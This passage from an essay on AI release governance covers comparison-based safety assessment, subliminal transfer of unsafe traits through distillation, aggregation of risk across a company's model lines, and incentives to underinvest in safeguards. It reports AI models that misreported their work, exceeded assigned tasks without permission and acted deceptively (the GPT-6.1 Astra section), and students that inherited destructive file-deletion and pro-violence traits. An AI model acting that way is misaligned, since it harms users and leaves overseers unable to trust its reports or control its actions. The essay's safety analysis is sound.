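A margin that is harmless in one comparison can become dangerous if a developer compares each release only with the one before it. Suppose Tarn allows a gain of 2 points each time. Tarn fully assesses Version 1, which scores 62%. The next five versions score 64%, 66%, 68%, 70% and 72%. Every one passes, yet Version 6 scores 10 points above the only version Tarn fully assessed. If Tarn had compared each release with Version 1, Version 3 would have failed.

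The Code largely prevents this drift by requiring a new reference model to have completed the full assessment. Version 2 skipped part of it, so it can't serve as the reference for Version 3. The six-month rule refers to completing "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. That wording counts against the argument a developer might make that Version 2 completed the assessment by doing everything the Code required. The Code would be clearer if it explicitly barred a model that passed by comparison from serving as a reference.

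The exception for models sold before July 2025 leaves a gap, since those models may never have had the kind of assessment the Code now requires. The gap matters mainly for small new models, which might not outscore everything from early 2025, whereas a new flagship normally will.

A fully assessed model can also become a new, higher reference for later versions. If Tarn fully assesses Version 3 and accepts its risks, later versions may be compared with 66% instead of 62%. Tarn will have examined the danger at that level, but a series of such decisions can still raise the risk that the company accepts. Fixed tier thresholds help because they stay the same when the reference changes.

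Anthropic's requirement for a separate analysis is more exposed to drift, because the earlier models used for comparison include any that it has analysed in a system card. Each modest gain therefore raises the level that the next model must significantly exceed. The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can continue. Anthropic's 2024 policy dealt with accumulation more directly, so a team couldn't avoid an assessment by splitting one large gain into several small ones. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training.

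### Whether smaller models inherit their teachers' dangers

A small model distilled from a larger one will often pass the comparison of scores because it is usually weaker, but staff still need to check whether it has picked up the larger model's bad behaviors. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that behaviors can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

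EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* describes the main experiment, in which researchers gave a GPT-4.1 teacher a fondness for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. In another version, they used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the students still encouraged crime and violence. According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the traits passed to students included support for killing a husband and for eliminating humanity.

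The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Scientific American compares a neural network to pushpins joined by strings. If training pulls one string in the student towards its position in the teacher, other parts of the student move towards the teacher too, provided the networks are very similar. Nature Asia reports the researchers' cautions that the mechanism is unclear and that a favourite animal is a simple trait.

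Later work disagrees about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, they used a system prompt that named ChatGPT while fine-tuning a student to favour wolves. With the same prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 8.9% for the original model. Someone testing the student without that prompt could have concluded that it was normal.

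Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did obtain the effect when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. They also found it between models that had different starting weights, training data, sizes or designs. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which holds that the teacher and student must begin with the same weights. But the effect was far weaker between unlike models. Tang and colleagues counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

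| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

These models were tiny by commercial standards, most with 160 million weights, and the traits were simple preferences, so the results don't show how likely a commercial model is to inherit a dangerous habit. They suggest that the risk is greatest for a specialised model fine-tuned from the flagship's weights, and smaller for a cheap model trained separately. The smaller risk may still not be negligible, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different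 models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as they would in a company's general-purpose distillation.

Experiments on agents provide evidence closer to a real safety problem. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), Dang, Xie and Younis trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. They had it complete 400 harmless tasks, discarded every record that contained words such as "delete" or "purge", and trained a student model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Distillation itself caused part of that increase, regardless of the teacher's habits. But the part due to the teacher's habit remained when the agents could investigate before acting. In that setting, 33.9% of the student's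 attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

The tendency to make destructive choices also passed between Llama models of different sizes, raising the rate of such choices by 13 to 15 percentage points. Results varied widely, however, with three runs of the main experiment producing rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. A developer that distils a model twice by the same recipe could therefore get one student that makes few destructive choices and another that makes them more than half the time, so a clean assessment of one student is weak evidence about the next.

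A developer can't rely on cleaning the training data either. In Dang and colleagues' study, a word filter and an AI auditor that checked the records both failed. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. Between 40% and 92% of the hidden signal's effect survived in their main models, but only 5% to 36% survived in a second family of models. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

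A good result for the teacher also cannot stand in for a test of the student. When Tang and colleagues rewrote the teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference grew stronger but less of it passed to the student. The teacher's score therefore did not reliably predict what the student would learn. The experiment used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word. Tang and colleagues consider this method especially relevant because developers increasingly use it. A few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

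Students may also pick up more serious attitudes from their teachers. *Imprinting* (2026) describes a student that accepted a risk of human harm after learning from a teacher that had done the same, while the student of a more careful teacher chose the safer option.

### What to reuse and what to repeat

Comparison can save a developer a lot of work. Suppose five of the versions Tarn fully assesses each year are minor updates, and a comparison takes 30 staff-weeks while a full assessment takes 150. If all five qualify for comparison, Tarn saves 600 staff-weeks a year, which more than doubles the time its assessors have left for repeat tests and incidents.

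Some of that work is redundant. Studies of how an attacker might obtain a pathogen, for example, don't change when Tarn updates General. The Code calls this model-independent information and allows a developer to use it for several models. Tarn can also reuse its test designs. If the new weights have the same protections as the old ones, it can reuse its assessment of those protections too.

Tests of the new model itself are harder to omit, and its place in the product range can't replace them. GPT-6.2 Sol did better than the older flagship GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's browser test, so it would have failed a check that it was no more capable than that flagship. A developer that checked only general ability could have missed the difference.

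Light benchmarks are even less suited to detecting bad tendencies. A student that deletes files too readily may score the same on biology and coding questions as one that archives them. The European rule requires the developer to consider tendencies, but it covers only differences that staff know of or have reason to suspect. A company that never tests how its agents treat other people's files may not know of any difference. Tarn should therefore list the tests that staff must run before they can say they know of no differences. These should include agent tasks with real consequences inside a closed environment, attempts to break the safeguards, and checks for hidden failures in the model's reports. Staff should run them with the same system prompts and tools that customers will use.

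If these tests add 10 staff-weeks to each comparison, Tarn still saves 550 staff-weeks over the five updates. It could then choose one of the five at random, after the comparison, and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. This would take 110 staff-weeks and reduce the saving to 440. Tarn would learn little from one check a year about how often comparisons go wrong, but a team that doesn't know which update will be chosen has less reason to distort the results.

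General's minor updates are the best candidates for relying on another model's assessment. Small's updates also qualify if staff compare each one with a fully assessed model and test its tendencies again every time Tarn distils it. Frontier and Next are poor candidates because new dangers are most likely to appear there first, and a model more capable than every earlier one has no suitable reference. Tarn could not recall Open's weights if a comparison proved mistaken, so it should fully assess each version before publishing them.

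## Adding up risk across all lines

A developer can assess each of its models correctly, find each one acceptable, and still run more total risk than its managers would knowingly accept. Risk limits usually apply to one model at a time, but the public faces the combined risk from all of them.

Suppose Tarn's staff estimate each line's chance of causing a severe incident in a given year, and Tarn allows each line at most 1%. The estimates, invented for this example, are 0.4% for Frontier, 0.3% for General, 0.2% for Small, 0.5% for Open and 0.6% for Next, so all five lines pass.

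To find the chance of at least one incident, staff start with the chance that nothing goes wrong anywhere. If the risks are independent, so that an incident in one line doesn't change the odds in another, they multiply the five chances of a year without an incident and subtract the result from 1:

P(at least one incident) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

1 − (0.996 × 0.997 × 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.994) ≈ 0.0198, or 1.98%

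This is slightly less than 2.0%, the sum of the five figures, because the sum double-counts any year with incidents in two lines.

The total risk is nearly double the 1% limit for a single line, and it can grow with every line the company adds. Five lines at exactly 1% each would give 4.9%, and ten would give 9.6%. A manager whose line stood at 1.4% could split it into two lines of 0.7% that would both pass, without making the public any safer.

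### One fault in three lines

Independence is a doubtful assumption for a company whose lines share code, staff and ancestors. Suppose Frontier, General and Small all rely on one misuse classifier. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that it fails in a way that causes a severe incident in all three. The teams left this out of their estimates because each assumed that the classifier would work. Including it raises the total to:

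1 − (0.98015 × 0.995) ≈ 0.0247, or about 2.5%

| | Without the shared failure | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0.4% | 0.90% |
| General | 0.3% | 0.80% |
| Small | 0.2% | 0.70% |
| Open | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| Next | 0.6% | 0.60% |
| At least one line | 1.98% | 2.47% |
| Frontier, General and Small in the same year | about 2 in 100 million | about 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

Every line still meets the 1% limit after its team adds the classifier failure, so a manager who reviewed the lines one by one would see nothing wrong. But the chance of at least one incident has risen by a quarter, and the chance that all three lines fail in the same year has risen about 200,000-fold.

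A shared cause can also lower the estimated chance of at least one incident. Suppose staff find that the three original estimates did include the classifier, and that 0.2 percentage points of each came from the same failure. The chance of at least one incident then drops from 1.98% to 1.59%, because incidents that staff had counted separately would happen together. But the chance of all three happening together is now 0.2%. Tarn therefore needs to know both the chance of any incident and the chance of several at once.

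### How nuclear regulators count several reactors

Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem at sites with more than one reactor. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that regulators traditionally set safety goals per reactor, largely because analysts assessed each reactor separately. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a goal of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. A site with six reactors could have almost six times the risk of a site with one, even if each reactor met that goal.

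Of the world's 191 reactor sites, 139 have several reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Multi-unit probabilistic safety assessment* (2023). Yet analysts usually study one reactor and assume that its neighbours are safe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage and radioactive releases at three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A 1983 assessment of the Seabrook plant in the United States had considered accidents involving more than one reactor, but the subject got little attention until Fukushima.

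The IAEA now distinguishes three yearly frequencies for a site: damage to exactly one reactor, to two or more, and to at least one. NRC staff have estimated the frequency of double damage for a real site with two nearly identical reactors. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, describe how the team started from the assessment of a single reactor and looked for links between the two:

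1. They listed events that could disrupt both reactors, such as earthquakes and the loss of power from the grid.
2. They listed what the reactors share, including switchyards and an alternative power source.
3. They looked for less visible links, such as identical pumps, common training, and fires that could spread between the buildings.

The team then gave each link a coupling factor, the chance that a failure in one reactor comes with the same failure in the other. For an event that strikes both reactors, the calculation is roughly:

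P(both) = P(first) × (c + p − c × p)

Here c is the coupling factor and p is the second reactor's own chance of damage. The team used a factor of 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1.0 for those involving very large groups of components.

Tarn could apply the same formula to General and Small. With a fairly weak coupling factor of 0.2, the chance that both have an incident in a year is 0.3% × (0.2 + 0.002 − 0.0004), or about 0.06%. That is about a hundred times the 0.0006% chance if they were independent.

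Cooper and Kuritzky estimated that a given reactor at the American site would be damaged about once in 8,000 years, and both reactors about once in 77,000. Independent reactors with the same individual risk would both be damaged in the same year only about once in 64 million years. Earthquakes accounted for 53% of the double accidents. Three bands of strong earthquakes alone accounted for 43% of the double accidents, although such earthquakes come only about once in 51,000 years. Grid failures likely to affect both reactors happen about once in 160 years but contributed only 8%, because they rarely led to damage at both. A company that looked only at its most frequent shared problems, such as brief outages of a monitoring system, could likewise miss rarer ones that contribute more risk.

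Cooper and Kuritzky warn against adding the risks of the two reactors, because that ignores the links between them and overstates the total. Here the sum is only about 5% too high, since accidents that damage both reactors are a tenth as frequent as damage to a given reactor, but an engineer can't use it to work out which link to cut.

These two American reactors share little equipment, which is partly why their joint risk is modest. The IAEA reports that for most of the multi-reactor sites its member states presented at a 2019 meeting, joint risk could be a high percentage of single-reactor risk, and that shared systems can contribute a significant part of that joint risk. AI model lines often have more in common than these two reactors do; Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, share all their weights.

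When an applicant wants to build several small modular reactors in one plant, NRC staff first review the risk from one module and then the accidents that could affect several modules. Tarn could similarly add to its separate assessments a joint review of the classifiers, ancestor models, monitoring systems and staff that several lines depend on.

### Where reactors are a poor guide

AI developers have far less failure data than such an assessment needs. A company needs about 600 line-years without a severe incident to be 95% confident that the yearly risk per line is below 0.5%. With five lines, Tarn would have to wait about 120 years, and its models would need to stay the same throughout.

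Even nuclear engineers have few operating records of common-cause failures, so Cooper and Kuritzky's team chose cautious coupling factors. NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 8)* (2025) also notes that computing problems limited the later stages of the analysis, which cover radioactive releases and their effects, to two kinds of initiating event.

The base results describe the plant as it was in 2012, and the draft report came out in 2025. A plant changes slowly enough for such a study to remain useful. Tarn releases 24 model versions a year, so even a one-year study would describe models most of its customers no longer used.

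An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can also choose when and where to strike. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make this point in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, and add that a model shared by many agents is an attractive target. If the attacker's reward grows with the number of agents but the resources needed for the attack don't, each additional agent makes an attack more worthwhile. Tarn's 0.5% for the classifier might therefore rise as more lines relied on it, even if the classifier didn't change.

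### Models that fail together or work together

A developer might try to reduce these risks by having a second model check the first, but models often make the same mistakes. If each missed 1% of dangerous requests, both would miss only 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four groups of three models under three conditions. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous. Combining models gave results near the middle of each group and did not reliably improve on its best member. These were medical questions, and some may have been hard for any model, so the study doesn't show how often two misuse classifiers would fail together. It is still a good reason to measure how much their errors overlap before treating the second as a backup.

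Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion mathematically for agents built on one foundation model, the general model underlying more specialised ones. In a large fleet, the agents' separate mistakes tend to average out, but a fault in the shared model doesn't. That fault sets a minimum for the average loss in the worst cases, however many agents the company adds. The paper's numbers are only illustrative. Its stronger claim, that monitoring can't reduce the risk of irreversible harm, depends partly on the assumption that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action. A company whose staff must approve such actions beforehand may be able to reduce that risk.

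Agents can also influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that harm can multiply when agents defer to their peers, and that a compromised agent might persuade others even after engineers cut the technical links an attack could spread through. This matters for products in which one line delegates work to another, as Fable 5.2 can.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, showed that models judged safe individually can add risk when people combine them, even if each works as its developer intended. The models in that study are now old, but a new model can still change the risk from models already on the market, so developers have to keep reconsidering earlier releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends evaluating how models interact and predicts that these evaluations will matter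 more as models gain access to outside systems.

Tarn can't test every combination of models. Its five lines form 26 groups of two or more, and a sixth line would raise that to 57. Customers may also add other companies' models. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a more selective method for AI systems that might cause harm collectively. Staff identify harmful strategies that would be easier for a group than for any one system, estimate whether the group could carry them out, and judge whether it is likely to try. For misuse by people, Tarn could replace the last step with an estimate of who has access to the models and what they might want.

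### Limits for the company and for each model

No developer appears to publish a numerical limit for the total risk from all its models. The non-profit Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 policies of eight companies and found that three had no public safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described dangerous capabilities in words. xAI used numbers, but these were test scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A developer can't combine such a score with another model's "High" rating to calculate a probability of harm.

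Anthropic has since come closer to a company-wide view. Under its current policy, Risk Reports will assess the "overall level of risk", although the policy's thresholds still concern particular capabilities. Anthropic also argues in the policy that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. Tarn's 2.5% annual risk amounts to one severe incident in about 40 years, so ten such companies would together cause one about every four years.

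To set a total, a company needs a common unit. For misuse risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm, which is the chance of each kind of incident multiplied by the damage it would do, counting only the harm that AI adds. The estimate depends on the model's capability and how the developer releases it. The proposal handles automated AI research separately, so a company would need another method for much of the risk from a prototype such as Next.

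Suppose an incident would cost the public $2 billion if it came from Frontier, $1 billion from General or Open, $0.5 billion from Small and $3 billion from Next. The expected harm is then $35 million a year without the shared classifier failure and about $52 million with it. The failure raises Tarn's expected harm by about half, while it raises the chance of at least one incident by a quarter.

A company-wide limit makes these additions visible and removes the advantage of splitting a line in two. On its own, however, it would allow a very dangerous line if the others were safe enough. Teams also find a limit on their own model easier to understand and test. According to Gordon and colleagues, British nuclear regulators use both kinds of limit, calculating the risk of death for a whole site but radiation doses from accidents for each facility. South Korea applies its limits on the risk of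 death to each reactor separately, even though one of its sites has nine.

Tarn should therefore keep the 1% limit for each line and add two more, say 2% for the chance of any severe incident and 0.1% for the chance that three or more lines fail together. It currently exceeds both new limits, at 2.47% and about 0.5%. Withdrawing Open would lower the chance of a severe incident to 1.98% but leave the chance of a joint failure unchanged. A backup classifier that stopped four out of five shared failures would lower the chance of a joint failure to about 0.1%, just at the limit, and the chance of a severe incident to 2.08%. Reducing Next's risk from 0.6% to 0.5% would then bring the chance of a severe incident down to 1.98%. This plan works only if the backup doesn't miss the same cases as the first classifier.

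### Are the numbers too uncertain to add?

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from people who build risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated how AI changed the risk in nine attack scenarios and found an increase in seven. But it advised against using its exact numbers for decisions, because the science was too new and the method too limited.

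Tarn's figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The true total would be about 0.8% if every estimate were three times too high, and 7.3% if every one were three times too low. With that much uncertainty, Tarn couldn't honestly claim to meet a 2% limit, and publishing a single figure of 2.47% would suggest more precision than the estimates have.

Uncertainty about how the lines affect one another is easier to handle. However they interact, the chance of at least one incident can't be smaller than the largest individual risk or greater than the sum of the risks. With the classifier failure included, those bounds are 0.9% and 3.5%. Tarn can therefore start with the sum, provided that each line's estimate includes the shared failures. If the sum is below the company's limit, staff can conclude that the overall risk is too, without a detailed model. The IAEA accepts a similar shortcut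 for reactor sites when analysts can show that the rough estimate is conservative and covers interactions between the units. Tarn's sum of 3.5% is over its 2% limit, so its staff have to study how the lines affect one another.

The NRC's advisers faced the same objection in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. They acknowledged that the risks were hard to quantify and that decisions would often rest mainly on engineering judgement, but they thought numerical goals would provide "important yardsticks" for that judgement. Tarn can use its estimates in the same way, to compare repairs. Even if the classifier failure is three times rarer than staff believe, Frontier, General and Small are about 70,000 times more likely to all fail in the same year than they would be if their risks were independent. That justifies building the backup, even though Tarn doesn't know whether its total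 risk is 1% or 7%.

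## How the interests of the parent and of each line diverge

Tarn's managers can agree on how much a safeguard would lower the company's risk and still disagree about buying it, because they count different losses. The manager of a line is usually responsible for that line's profit, while top management is responsible for the profit of all five lines. Neither has a direct financial reason to count harm to outsiders that Tarn will never have to pay for.

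### Who gains from one safeguard

Suppose a better misuse filter would cut Small's yearly risk of a severe incident from 0.2% to 0.1%. Tarn's staff have raised their damage estimate from $0.5 billion after finding that one attack could spread through thousands of apps built on Small. They now expect an incident to cost Small $3 billion and its sister lines $12 billion. Outsiders would lose another $30 billion without compensation. These figures are invented.

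The filter lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, so its expected yearly benefit is a thousandth of the losses the decision-maker counts.

| Losses counted | Loss per incident | Expected yearly benefit | Worth $10 million a year? | Worth $20 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small's own | $3 billion | $3 million | No | No |
| All of Tarn's | $15 billion | $15 million | Yes | No |
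| Tarn's and outsiders' | $45 billion | $45 million | Yes | Yes |

If the filter costs $10 million a year, the parent would buy it and Small would not, because Small ignores the losses of its sister lines. The parent can solve this, for example by ordering Small to install the filter. If the filter costs $20 million a year, the parent wouldn't buy it either, although everyone together would be $25 million a year better off if it did. Better management inside Tarn can't solve that, because the company as a whole would lose money on the filter.

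The $45 million is somewhat high, because rivals gain when customers leave Tarn for them. Even if rivals gained every dollar that Tarn lost, the filter would still be worth $30 million a year to everyone combined.

### What a shared name does

Most of the $12 billion comes from customers who stop trusting General or Frontier because of something Small did. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) models this kind of loss. In the model, a company puts the name of an established product on a new one whose quality buyers can judge only by using it. The name works as a bond, which the company forfeits if it misleads buyers. If the new product turns out badly, buyers may decide that the old one is poor too, so the company has a reason not to put the name on a bad product.

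When Tarn puts its name on Small, it risks General's $3 billion in yearly sales. Small's manager gets the extra sales that the name brings, but General's manager loses the most if Small fails.

Customers may have good reason to blame the whole company. Miklós-Thal (2012), in *Linking reputations through umbrella branding*, argues that a shared name can be a credible signal that the quality of two products is correlated, although it can't prove that either is good. The quality of AI lines is often linked through distillation or a common classifier, so a bank that suspends General after an incident with Small may be making a sensible guess that General has a similar problem.

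In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, a 1993 working paper published as an article in 1996, Tirole asks why any one member would protect a group's good name. The answer depends on how much outsiders can observe. Members would have no reason to behave well if outsiders could see nothing of what each one did, but outsiders who could see everything wouldn't need the group's reputation as a guide. In Tirole's example, a car buyer doesn't know who built the car, but the workers stay careful because the manufacturer can observe them and dismiss the bad ones. Likewise, a patient who uses a hospital's app may not know which Tarn model wrote the answer, so Small's team has little reputation of its own to lose, and the parent has to provide the discipline.

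Tirole's model also suggests that a damaged reputation can be slow to recover. In his main example, a single period of unusual temptation can leave a society permanently corrupt. People who have cheated have less reason to be honest afterwards, and newcomers, who are suspected too, see little to gain from honesty. Similarly, a team that takes over Small after an incident could find that customers distrust the team whatever it does, though nobody has tested this for AI companies.

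*The Economics of Collective Brands*, which studies names shared by several producers, finds that members may free ride on the group's reputation and invest less in quality. But it also identifies conditions in which a shared name leads to higher quality than separate firms would achieve.

### Do customers punish the sister products?

The best-known direct evidence comes from toys, and it doesn't fit the assumption that sister lines would lose $12 billion. In 2007 the American consumer safety regulator issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls were for lead, and almost all the toys came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) examined monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, grouped by manufacturer and type of toy. Of the recalled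 toys, 78% were no longer selling, and shops took the rest off their shelves. Any fall in sales therefore reflected what parents had concluded about other toys.

At Christmas 2007, manufacturers that had recalled a type of toy sold about 30% less of that type than they otherwise would have. Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% less than in 2005. Yet recalling one type of toy didn't further reduce a manufacturer's sales of its other types, which did better than the toys of manufacturers with no recalls. In the version published in 2012, Freedman and colleagues counted 212 recalls but again found large losses across the industry and none for a manufacturer's dissimilar toys. Similarly, earlier studies of car recalls that they cite found that demand fell for the recalled model and for other companies' cars of a similar size, but not for the manufacturer's other cars.

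These comparisons are imperfect because toys go in and out of fashion, so it is hard to say what a company would have sold without the recalls. A general downturn is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since video game sales rose by about 43% between 2006 and 2007 and book sales were flat.

Freedman and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of losses. Toy buyers may not have thought that a lead-painted train meant the same company's dolls were less safe. They may not have known that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys. Large manufacturers may also have spent money rebuilding their reputations or steered customers towards their unaffected products.

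AI customers may behave differently. A company that builds an app on Small has a contract with Tarn and knows that Tarn also makes General. The two models also do similar work, so they are more like two toys of the same type than like a train and a doll. Rasmusen (2016) cites a study of a company that put a successful brand's name on a new product that failed. Existing customers then bought less of the main brand. Tarn should still treat the $12 billion as a guess. If the sister lines lost nothing, the filter would be worth only $3 million a year to the parent, the same as to Small, and the parent wouldn't pay $10 million for it either. Tarn could get a better estimate by checking whether customers of the other lines cancel or ask questions after small incidents.

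The outsiders whom Tarn doesn't compensate include rival developers, who would lose business if an incident at Tarn frightened customers away from every AI developer.

A company might try to contain the damage by selling each line under its own name. *A Model of Brand Architecture Choice* finds that separate names can be better when products are made in similar ways and sold to similar customers, as AI models often are. Separate names commit the company to investing in both products, because it is no longer tempted to neglect one and rely on the other's reputation, as it would be under a shared name.

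For severe AI risks, however, separate names could make matters worse. If renaming Small halved the sister lines' losses to $6 billion, the filter would be worth $9 million to the parent instead of $15 million, and the parent would no longer pay $10 million for it. Small would be as dangerous as before, and General would still share its weaknesses, but customers would no longer have a shared name to alert them to the connection.

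### Harm that a company can't pay for

Outsiders harmed by a company can go uncompensated because the law doesn't require compensation, because they can't prove who harmed them, or because the company doesn't have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies the last case. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful that person is.

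In Shavell's model, the ideal amount of care minimises the cost of the care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the harm. An injurer who can't pay for all of the harm weighs their own assets instead of L, and so takes too little care. If those assets are low enough, the injurer's best choice is to take no care.

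Tarn's example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every $10 million a year spent on Small's safeguards halves the remaining risk, so that p(x) = 0.2% × (½)^(x/10), where x is annual spending in millions of dollars.

| Losses counted | Best yearly spending | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (Small) | Nothing | 0.20% |
| $15 billion (Tarn) | $10.6 million | 0.10% |
| $45 billion (everyone) | $26.4 million | 0.03% |

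Anyone who could lose less than about $7.2 billion would spend nothing on care, because the first dollar spent would save them less than a dollar. A company worth $15 billion would spend $10.6 million on care whether a court could order it to pay $15 billion or $45 billion.

The legal rule also affects how much a company spends on safety. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a company with $17 billion in assets could cause $45 billion of harm, all of it payable as damages. Under strict liability, it would spend about $12.4 million a year on safety and face an expected liability of $14.4 million, for a total of $26.8 million. If a negligence rule freed it from all liability once it spent $26.4 million, the ideal amount, it would spend that much because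 the total would be slightly lower, even though its assets would cover less than half of the harm. With $15 billion in assets, it would again spend too little. The calculation also assumes that courts know how much care is right, which they have hardly begun to settle for AI.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* points out that judgment-proof injurers can also take too much care under some conditions. One reason is that a court cannot take money already spent on safety, so care effectively costs the injurer slightly less than its price. With a yearly risk of 0.2%, the discount is about 0.2% of the cost, which is too little to matter to Tarn.

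Shavell's theory also concerns whether to run an activity at all. A company may launch a product that is profitable only because the company won't pay for most of the harm the product causes. Even if Tarn spent the right amount on Small's safeguards, it might still offer Small to some users or in some countries when the expected harm of doing so exceeds the value of the service.

### Work that is hard to measure

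Small's manager might neglect safety even if every loss fell on Small, because people can see sales but not prevented incidents. If the filter cut Small's yearly risk of a severe incident from 0.2% to 0.1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from 98% to 99%, so nobody could tell from Small's record whether the manager had bought the filter.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains what happens when an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job. Its example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters of this arrangement expect the teacher to work harder, while critics expect the teacher to stop developing pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing and teach only what is on the test.

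In the model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into each task. A simplified version for Small's manager, leaving out the cost of an uncertain income, is:

benefit to the manager = a × sales effort + b × safety effort + salary − C(total effort)

The employer sets the reward rates, a for sales and b for safety, and C is the burden of the work on the manager. Since C depends only on total hours, an hour of sales work is as burdensome as an hour of safety work. If a is higher than b, the manager moves hours to sales. Raising b would correct this, but the employer can reward only what it can measure. If the measure is very noisy, rewarding it makes the manager's income depend on luck. The harder safety is to measure, the weaker the reward for sales should be. Under some conditions the best contract is a fixed salary, even if the employer can measure sales perfectly.

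Two other remedies follow from the same model. The employer can restrict what employees do instead of paying them to do something else, and it can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Tarn could forbid Small to launch without the filter and give safety work to people who have no sales targets.

### OpenAI's Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship update meant for ChatGPT and its programming product Codex, in October as planned (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, had sometimes misreported what it had done, and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without asking. OpenAI had launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because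 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra by saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. She also acknowledged "a trade-off" in such decisions. The model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because the announcement came a day before its developer conference.

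OpenAI may have held back the Astra model to protect its other lines. The company was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach and for a model that had accessed an Australian health database, and one more incident could have hurt Sol and ChatGPT as well as Astra. But OpenAI hasn't described a dispute in which the Astra team wanted to launch and top management refused. The team may have wanted to wait too, because customers who give an agent long tasks with little supervision need accurate reports from it. Holding back a model that its own buyers would dislike doesn't tell us much about how the company treats harm to outsiders.

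The decision also meant giving up only an improvement to OpenAI's flagship line, not the whole line, because GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, remained available. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol even though they tended to leave obstacles out of their reports. It may have judged this fault milder, or it may have been under more pressure to release, and the outcomes alone don't show which.

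### Parents that earn their money elsewhere

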